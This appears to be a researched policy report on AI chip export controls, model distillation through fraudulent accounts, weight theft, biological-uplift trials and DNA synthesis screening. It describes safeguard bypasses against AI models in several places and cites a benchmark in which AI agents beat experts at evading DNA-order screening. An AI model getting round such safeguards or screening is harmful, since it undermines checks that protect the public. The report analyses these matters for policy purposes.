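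Both have an interest in ending the controls, and Huang expected the Chinese market to be worth $50 billion in 2026. A company can also be expected to lose market share when a government bans its best products, even if the replacements are worse. Grunewald and Fist report that only two of the 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Companies also would not be paying smugglers if they had a satisfactory domestic chip.

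The argument still has some merit. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy an inferior chip while it could get Nvidia's. The controls gave Huawei customers, who bring it money and practice. Pakistan learned to make its own inverters after Britain stopped selling them, but advanced chips are far harder to copy, and the controls on manufacturing equipment are meant to keep them that way. The two kinds of control depend on each other, because stopping chip sales creates demand for Chinese chips that China can't fully meet without the machines to make them.

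Nvidia also plays down the value of smuggled systems, telling AP that diversion is "a losing proposition across the board" because it provides no service or support for them. Lack of support would have seriously handicapped Libya, which had nobody else to ask. Chinese AI companies, however, have engineers who have used Nvidia's chips for years, and the chips arrive in complete, tested servers that need very little integration. Without Nvidia's support, more machines probably stand idle after a fault. But if that had made them a bad purchase, prices in China should have fallen well below American ones, and Grunewald and Fist found no sign of that.

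### From refusal to licensed sales

The controls of October 2022 covered chips above certain performance levels and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits a year later, and those chips then needed licences too. Nvidia then designed the H20. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) revised the controls again, covering both chips and chipmaking equipment.

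Since then the United States has loosened some controls and tightened others. The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect that January. BIS would now review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The exporter had to show that its sales to China would not delay chips for American customers, and could send China no more than half as many as it sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment to confirm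 that the chips were no more powerful than the licence said. The buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

The conditions protect American supply better than they limit military use. A laboratory can measure a chip's performance before it leaves, but BIS has to rely mainly on the buyer's promises about what happens to it afterward. This problem has been less urgent than it looked, because none of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026 and Nvidia later said it had stopped selling the H200 to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

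On 19 November 2026 the United States closed the gap that Lui allegedly used. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the user has its headquarters in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers the United Arab Emirates, with a different exception. Malaysia had already introduced its own permit for American AI chips in July 2025, as The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* reports. Smugglers can move to other countries, but the rule allows BIS to add more to the list, and each move takes time and requires new partners.

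Four days later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, on the Entity List along with six other Southeast Asian firms. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Megaspeed could still buy chips in the meantime.

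### The case for stricter enforcement

In 2025 BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and an annual budget of $191 million. Grunewald and Fist calculate that the likely profits from three smuggling cases were more than twice what BIS spends on enforcement. They argue that more money would pay for itself, because the fine for one large case could exceed the entire budget. This assumes that BIS can find the smugglers and collect the fines, which is hard when the company is a shell and its owners are in China.

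The companies that sell the chips know more than BIS does, but have had limited reason to look for smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does only if they have "knowledge" of it, which can include ignoring obvious warning signs. But according to Grunewald and Fist, BIS has reportedly been reluctant to fine companies without proof that they knew.

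The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would pay insiders to come forward. Anyone whose information led to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fine. The broker who arranges a shipment knows where it is going, which an inspector may be unable to tell from a warehouse full of replicas. Older cases suggest the approach could work, since bank employees exposed Iraq's American credit line and the Tinners helped to expose the Khan network.

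### Checking where a chip is

A different approach is to ask the chip. Avellar and Grunewald describe a check in which a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so another machine can't reply in its place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds to come back, then the chip's distance from the server is at most

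300 × *t* / 2 = 150*t* kilometres.

A reply within five milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is well over 1,500 kilometres from there. An owner could delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer. Real networks are slower than light, so the servers have to be fairly near the chips for the result to be useful. The test also needn't reveal a chip's exact location, which should make it easier for honest customers to accept.

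The timing test would have exposed the replicas in the Super Micro case, because they had no working chips to respond to it. But it works only on chips that are switched on and connected, and the buyer in that case was supposedly keeping its servers in storage. A rule would need to set how long a chip can go without responding before someone inspects it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend starting with the timing test, then using video or on-site inspections where something seems wrong, with inspectors confirming that the equipment runs. They rate the test as highly effective, but no government has yet used it to enforce export controls.

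The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. It would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act in March 2026. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed, Eastland reports. Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can report where chips are.

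Two other measures were due to go into the same bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Blackwell. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues say it would be permanent. The Match Act would further restrict the chipmaking tools that companies such as ASML can sell to China, which still provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue. An earlier version would have stopped ASML's staff from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the revised one would let them continue with American permission. This is a significant concession, because China's foundries depend on these older machines until they have an EUV machine of their own, and keeping them accurate takes spare parts and people who know them well.

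## Access to AI models: rented computing, copied outputs and stolen weights

A company that can't import enough advanced chips can still try to get what those chips produce. It can rent computing time in another country. It can use a foreign model through an online account, under a false identity if the seller won't serve its country. It can save the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Or it can obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by stealing them or, if the owner has published them, downloading them.

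Rented computing, copied outputs and stolen weights differ in how much work they leave for the buyer, as centrifuge parts and whole plants do. They also differ in how much the supplier can take back.

| Route | What it delivers | What the user must supply | What the supplier can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Computing time | Engineers, data and a training method | Future use of the chips |
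| False accounts | Answers from a finished model | Payment and a convincing identity | Access, once it spots the account |
| Distillation | Training material that carries some of the model's skills | A model to train, chips and engineers | Access, but not the answers already saved |
| Weights | The model itself | Chips to run it | Nothing |

### Renting chips abroad

American chip controls mostly restrict where a chip goes and who receives it. A Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre without receiving them, and its engineers can train a model there from China and download it. The company keeps the model even if the data centre ends the lease.

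For years BIS, the American export control office, did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, as long as no technology or source code changed hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm note, cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Congress was then considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. The firm says the bill suggests legislators thought BIS lacked this power.

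BIS can also attach conditions to chip sales, as it did when it required Chinese buyers of the H200 to screen remote users. It can also set conditions on exports to Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries, now that these need a licence. Conditions on new sales do little about chips already abroad.

A 2023 executive order required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari considers such checks straightforward for a single provider, though a customer can split its work among several. Cloud companies already record chip use, power and network traffic for billing. In one dataset, software used similar records to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Even so, a data centre operator can enforce a rule more easily than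 BIS can after a sale, because the operator has the machines and can switch them off.

### How distillation works

The developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model and saves the answers. It then gives its "student" model the same prompts and has it predict each answer a word or part of a word at a time. Whenever the student assigns too low a probability to the teacher's next word, the training software adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. With enough examples, the student learns to handle new prompts somewhat as the teacher would.

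Developers routinely make cheaper versions of their own models by training a new model (the student) on the answers of an existing one (the teacher). Toner (2026), in testimony to a Senate committee, cites a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean on the method. Answers that include the teacher's working are especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the conclusion. The teacher can also write practice problems or mark the student's attempts.

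Distillation therefore requires a lot of absorptive capacity. The copier needs a reasonably good model to start with, chips to train it on, and engineers who know which answers are worth collecting. Chinese AI laboratories have the engineers, so the technique is more useful to them than Khan's drawings were to Libya.

### The allegations against Chinese laboratories

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does not sell access to them in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get round this restriction. It accused Alibaba in June, in a letter that Reuters saw, and gave figures in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). OpenAI, the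 maker of ChatGPT, made its own accusation on 30 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). The table's details of that case come from IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

| Laboratory | Accuser | Exchanges | Accounts | Alleged target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
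| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, February | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of the 24,000 | Coding, data analysis, vision, using tools and operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 | Coding and coordinating tools |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, September | Over 151 million, May to July | Over 3,500 | Claude's capabilities, to improve Alibaba's Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | OpenAI, September | – | Over 15,000 users, with a core group linked to Moonshot | Hidden reasoning |

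The laboratories allegedly bought much of this access from commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' prompts with other customers' ordinary requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. A customer of these resellers loses very little when one account closes, unlike Libya, whose supply depended on a single network that a few informers could expose.

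The American government has backed the companies. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cyber security agency named six Chinese firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the firms had extracted billions of tokens, or word fragments, since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy.

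Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) report that Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no commitments. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that by September China was threatening countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models.

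The officials are right that the technique is standard, but that doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts. Anthropic says it traced some traffic to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched other requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details make the February allegations fairly convincing, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check the account records.

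### How much of a model passes to the copy

Even if accurate, the account records show what the laboratories collected, not how much it improved their models. Anthropic claims that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that people wrongly take this progress as proof that chip controls have failed, but it gives no measurement of that dependence. It attributes less than 1 per cent of the February total to DeepSeek, so the traffic it detected probably explains little of that company's success, though DeepSeek may have collected far more elsewhere.

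Calling distillation the core of Chinese AI strategy also seems too strong. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens of general text before refining them, and a few billion tokens of a rival's answers can help only with the refining. That help may still be valuable, because good worked examples of difficult tasks are expensive to produce.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Its report, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, says distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that is cheaper to run. It cannot reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips. A partial copy may be enough for a manufacturer that wants a model to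 do one job, but a laboratory trying to overtake OpenAI needs much more.

A seller can also make copying harder. Anthropic said that, according to early evidence, its newer safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 per cent, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. According to later unconfirmed reports, DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because its defences were looser. Britain faced the same problem when it stopped the inverter sales to Pakistan and had to ask other supplier countries to follow. Anthropic shares technical warning signs with other developers, which should help, but Martindale notes that a laboratory can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, in which case the developer sees only ordinary customers.

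### Why nobody can recall weights

Stealing the weights gives the thief the whole model, including abilities that the developer has kept from the public. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the largest open models at around one terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a copy takes

8,000 gigabits / 1 gigabit per second = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. Khan's centrifuge drawings were just as easy to copy, but a buyer still had to build the machines. Weights are a finished product. They need standard software and suitable chips, and nobody has to learn to assemble them.

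No government could remove a stolen model the way the United States shipped away Libya's centrifuges, because the thief can hand over one copy and keep another. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem even when the developer cooperates, since ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A developer also can't withdraw weights it has already published.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development, but this part of his argument doesn't depend on that view. It requires someone to get the weights out first. The best-known American prosecution, of a former Google engineer indicted in 2024, concerned AI trade secrets shared with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Trade secrets can help a company build a model, but the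 company still has to train it.

### What a copier still lacks

Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one copy takes only a few. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight H100s each can hold a one-terabyte model with room to spare. The pair would cost about $560,000 at the price Greg Lui allegedly paid for such servers. A small company could afford that, so acquiring the weights is an unusually cheap way to use a model privately.

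Anthropic describes Fable, one of its models, as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A rival with stolen weights would need huge numbers of chips to offer the public a similar service.

The thief would also have trouble making the next model. Stealing the weights doesn't provide the training data or the staff who know why one training run worked and another failed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the cost of leading models grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold a year. The thief could adapt the stolen model and use it to help with research, but without a large supply of chips would have to keep stealing to stay close to the leading models.

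DeepSeek's experience shows how much chips can matter even to an excellent laboratory. Lawfare reports that the company delayed its V4 model after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, then went back to Nvidia's. It uses Huawei chips to run the finished model. A Chinese technology blogger said V4 handles only text because DeepSeek was short of computing power and money.

### The licence requirement on Mythos and Fable

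In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first US rule to control model weights directly. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and restricted access to two models already in use. It told Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing Mythos or Fable to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice.

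Officials reportedly worried that someone had found a way past the safeguards and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Emerson had made much the same argument about its inverters in 1978. Both companies stood to lose business, which is a reason to test their claims independently, though the argument may still be right.

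Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular transaction. Such letters have usually concerned sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to named Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In this one, Commerce cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and another to stop goods reaching foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown points out that the second power concerns specific countries, such as China and Russia, and that Commerce had never before used it to impose a worldwide requirement. The letter also treated online access as an export, contrary to the bureau's earlier advice. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

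A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the requirement for Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. They had lasted eighteen days. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. According to The Free Press Journal, government researchers tested the safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July.

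The episode worked more like a product recall than an export control. It gave Anthropic a strong reason to fix a suspected fault quickly, but it also cut off every legitimate user. A lasting ban on foreign users would be much harder to enforce, because Chinese laboratories were already using false identities to access Claude. The government could shut off the models so quickly only because Anthropic still held the weights.

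### How long a control on models can matter

A control on a closed model loses much of its value once anyone can download an equally good open one. DeepSeek estimated in its technical report that V4 trailed the leading models by three to six months. If that lag held for open models, a foreign user who lost access to Fable in June could have expected a substitute between September and December. The true lag may be longer, since a company has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is.

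It probably is longer for the skills that worried Commerce. In July the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot that was about to become free to download. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control through known browser flaws | 0 of 41 tasks | About 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in a simulated 32-step network attack | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
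| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest |

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same results from them. Those safeguards may also help to explain the gap, because a laboratory that distils a model through customer accounts can't easily collect answers the model refuses to give, and would have to develop those skills itself. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and its users can keep running it whatever Moonshot later decides. The weaker open model may therefore be more useful to someone planning an attack than the stronger closed one.

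A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. The partners exempted in June included American operators of critical infrastructure, who could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had an equally capable model. The benefit depends on how quickly they repair what they find, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

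They also compare controls on models with the American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s, which largely collapsed by 2000 because the software and the knowledge behind it spread freely. The comparison fits published weights well but closed models less well, because their developers have not published them and few others have the chips to train an equivalent. The lag depends on companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba continuing to give away models that are expensive to make. If they stopped, or if China restricted the release of its best models, a control on closed models could matter for much longer.

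## Small groups: what money bought Aum Shinrikyo, and what AI advice and hired laboratories add

The buyers discussed so far have been states, or companies with their own engineers. Aum Shinrikyo was a religious sect that grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later tried to start one. On 20 March 1995, his followers released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Aum had also spent years working on biological weapons, which apparently never hurt anyone.

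### What Aum could buy

In preliminary findings published in *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations estimated that Aum had more than $1 billion in assets and 40,000 to 60,000 members, with three times as many in Russia as in Japan. Those assets were about ten times the reported price of Libya's order from the Khan network. Most of the money probably never went on weapons, but Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the sect was willing to spend millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons.

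Aum had little trouble getting ordinary military goods. It bought AK-47 rifles, machinery to make more and a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations lists one member who organised a shooting tour to a Russian military base and another who ran two companies affiliated with the sect. Aum also bought land in Australia, where it hoped to find uranium. The Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told* reports that the sect opened a New York office in 1987 that tried to obtain high-tech equipment and software.

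At least one American manufacturer asked what Aum wanted its equipment for. Laser Wars' *A Japanese Doomsday Cult's Secret Search for Laser Weapons* describes about two weeks of talks over an industrial laser worth some $400,000, in which the sect's answers only raised more questions. American officials still paid Aum little attention before the subway attack, and one told the Senate staff that "they weren't on our radar screen".

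The sect was much more cautious about acquiring what its biological programme most needed, a dangerous microbe. It decided against ordering one from a culture collection, which supplies legitimate laboratories, presumably because investigators could have traced the order after an attack. It tried other sources, including theft, and ended up with a weakened vaccine strain of the anthrax bacterium, which a sympathiser seems to have provided.

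### Why the biological weapons failed

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is the best account of the biological programme and draws on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, recounts that in 1990 and 1993 Aum sprayed large amounts of the material it had made around Tokyo without harming anyone, and that members who accidentally inhaled it stayed well. One member nearly drowned in a tank of it and showed no sign of illness.

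Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, blamed the failure of the sect's biological weapons on a lack of practical skill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports him saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied virology and had no such feel for bacteria. After the biological weapons failed, the sect turned to sarin. Its chemical work was only partly successful, since most of its attempts to assassinate people with chemical agents other than sarin failed.

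Bleek thinks Aum's biological programme most likely failed because the group never had a dangerous microbe. If so, the programme failed at procurement, before anyone could find out whether Endo's team had the skill to use one. Bleek expects the team would have failed at the later stages too, but the record contains no direct test of this.

Rosenau (2001) concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that biological weapons are much harder to make than many people claim, since a group with so much money, dedication and motivation could not make them. That conclusion is reasonable, but Aum was also badly run. Its members researched earthquake machines in Nikola Tesla's archive and tended to lose interest in a project before solving its technical problems. Bleek attributes the failure about equally to the sect's bungling and to the difficulty of the task. A more patient group might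 have got further.

In late 1990 the police also interrupted the weapons work, without knowing it existed, by arresting three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect expected a raid, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not resume serious biological work until 1992.

### A trial of AI advice

Iraq paid German engineers to answer its centrifuge team's questions. A small group can now use an AI model, at any hour and for very little money, to answer some questions that once required an expert. The practical issue is uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it.

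*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test of this. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI. Everyone had safety training and four hours' practice with AI models beforehand, but nobody taught them any biology.

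The tasks were modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and used a harmless one. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. A difference of one person is very weak evidence about whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of a novice's odds.

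The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. On a typical task, people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to more than twice the success rate. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is another reason for caution.

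There were other signs of a small benefit. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the group without AI. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI became less confident in it, while those who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped.

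The trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so it tested advice with most of the procurement already done. It also kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to use the product of one step in the next, where integration problems would appear.

Tests on paper or on a computer have tended to find larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects the main studies with human participants, several of which appear here:

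| Study | Participants | Type of task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Written | At most mild uplift, not statistically significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | Slightly better with AI, but too few people to tell |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written plans | Scores 2.5 times as high with its Opus 4 model |
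| Computer tasks, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer | 4.2 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | About 1.4 times the success rate, possibly no effect |

In the written trial of Opus 4, participants had up to two days to draft a plan, which the consultancy Deloitte graded against a list of key steps, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). A good plan is necessary, but Hong's novices had to carry one out in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also contrasts computer work with bench work. It suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask better questions and check the answers.

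### Newer models

All these models are now old. A 2024 review co-written by Sara Hooker concluded that AI models posed no immediate biological risk. Developers are less confident about the models of 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* assessment also covers the more capable Mythos 5, which the company treats as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic thought the weaker Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability, though it was uncertain about this.

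SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks. The experts still had to contribute, because the model's judgement was limited.

These assessments don't necessarily contradict the 2025 trial. They cover models about a year newer than those in the trial, and the strongest warnings concern experts and well-funded groups, whom Hong and colleagues did not study. Iraq's engineers could use Bruno Stemmler's centrifuge drawings because they had already tried to build a centrifuge, and a trained biologist may benefit from an AI model in much the same way. A developer also has to decide on safeguards before anyone can run an eight-week laboratory trial, so it makes sense for the developer to assume a model has a dangerous ability if it cannot rule that out.

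The evidence behind the newer assessments is thinner, though. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either Reflection's Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3 to plan on paper how to reconstruct a virus. The company says the result was not statistically significant and that such a test does not measure laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials. Because the trial compares two models, it tests whether Beam would add to an existing risk but not how large that risk already was. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to run more tests with people and to commission independent assessments. Nobody appears to have published a trial like Hong's with a 2026 model.

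### How much of a barrier tacit knowledge is

Whether advice can replace an expert depends largely on how much of the expert's skill is tacit. Brent and McKelvey argue in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They think this so-called tacit knowledge can be broken down into separate abilities, many of which a model can explain in words.

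Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb in 2011 using information from the internet, without any scientific training. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), which examines their argument, points out that besides following instructions, he had to choose between methods and fix unexpected problems without a teacher. Brent and McKelvey consider what he did more complicated than laboratory work with animal viruses. They also asked three AI models from 2024 about recreating a known virus and judged the guidance accurate.

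Breivik's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was doing chemistry. Aum also succeeded with chemistry but failed with biology, which Danzig attributed to the different kind of skill needed to work with living things. An expert can also judge a model's answer accurate even when a novice couldn't carry it out.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley defends the older view with a Soviet example. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received detailed instructions and samples for an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had designed, but it still took five years to produce the weapon. Scientists from the institute had to come to the plant and work alongside its staff, and adapting the process to the new site took three years of testing.

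She also objects that some analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of laboratory tips that can be written down. People can explain some skills when asked but may be unaware of others, and a team can have knowledge that no single member has and that is lost when the team breaks up. A novice also can't tell when a model's advice is wrong. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, likewise holds that people learn laboratory skills from a mentor at the bench. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* describes the step from digital design to physical work as a "significant pinch point". By contrast, the Belfer Center at Harvard says that AI models can substitute for knowledge that once took decades to acquire. Richard Moulange makes a similar case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, partly because AI has designed working viruses that infect bacteria. That result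 is impressive, but it concerns design and is little evidence of what an untrained person could do in a laboratory.

The Soviet case is strong evidence that written instructions can fail even with professional staff. It may overstate the difficulty for a small group, because the plant was trying to produce a military weapon in industrial quantities.

Hong's trial gives some support to each side. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn sterile technique, and how to judge cells by eye, from a mentor. Yet more than half the novices without AI managed it. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. These were failures of explicit knowledge, which newer models may well make less often. So tacit knowledge looks like a weaker barrier to individual techniques than many experts assumed, as Brent and McKelvey argue.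 The trial did not test whether novices could join the stages together, so Ouagrham-Gormley's point about that still stands.

### Ordering DNA

A person who can't perform a laboratory step can sometimes pay a company to do it. The most established of these services is DNA synthesis, in which a customer sends a genetic sequence and receives the physical DNA. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a test of AI models' hazardous knowledge, warned that outsourcing and automation might make shortages of equipment and materials easier to overcome.

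Many DNA companies screen their orders. Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, describes the process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The company compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A group of manufacturers agreed on a common procedure in 2009, and the US government published guidance the following year, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

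Tests have found weaknesses in the screening. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents did better than the median human expert at a task that involved evading it. Software makers can respond with updates. Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons* says that screening caught 97 per cent of threats after one such update, but that figure comes from a machine-written summary and needs confirmation. It also doesn't cover companies that don't use the software.

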